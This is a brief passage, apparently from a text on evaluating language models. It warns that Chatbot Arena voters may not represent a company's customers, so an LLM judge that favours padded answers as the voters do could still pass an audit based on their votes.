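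All these uses of human labels assume that the people who give them represent the people the model is for. Du and colleagues warn that votes on Chatbot Arena may not represent everyone. If the voters like padded answers more than a company's customers do, a judge that scores padded answers as highly as the voters do would pass an audit based on their votes.
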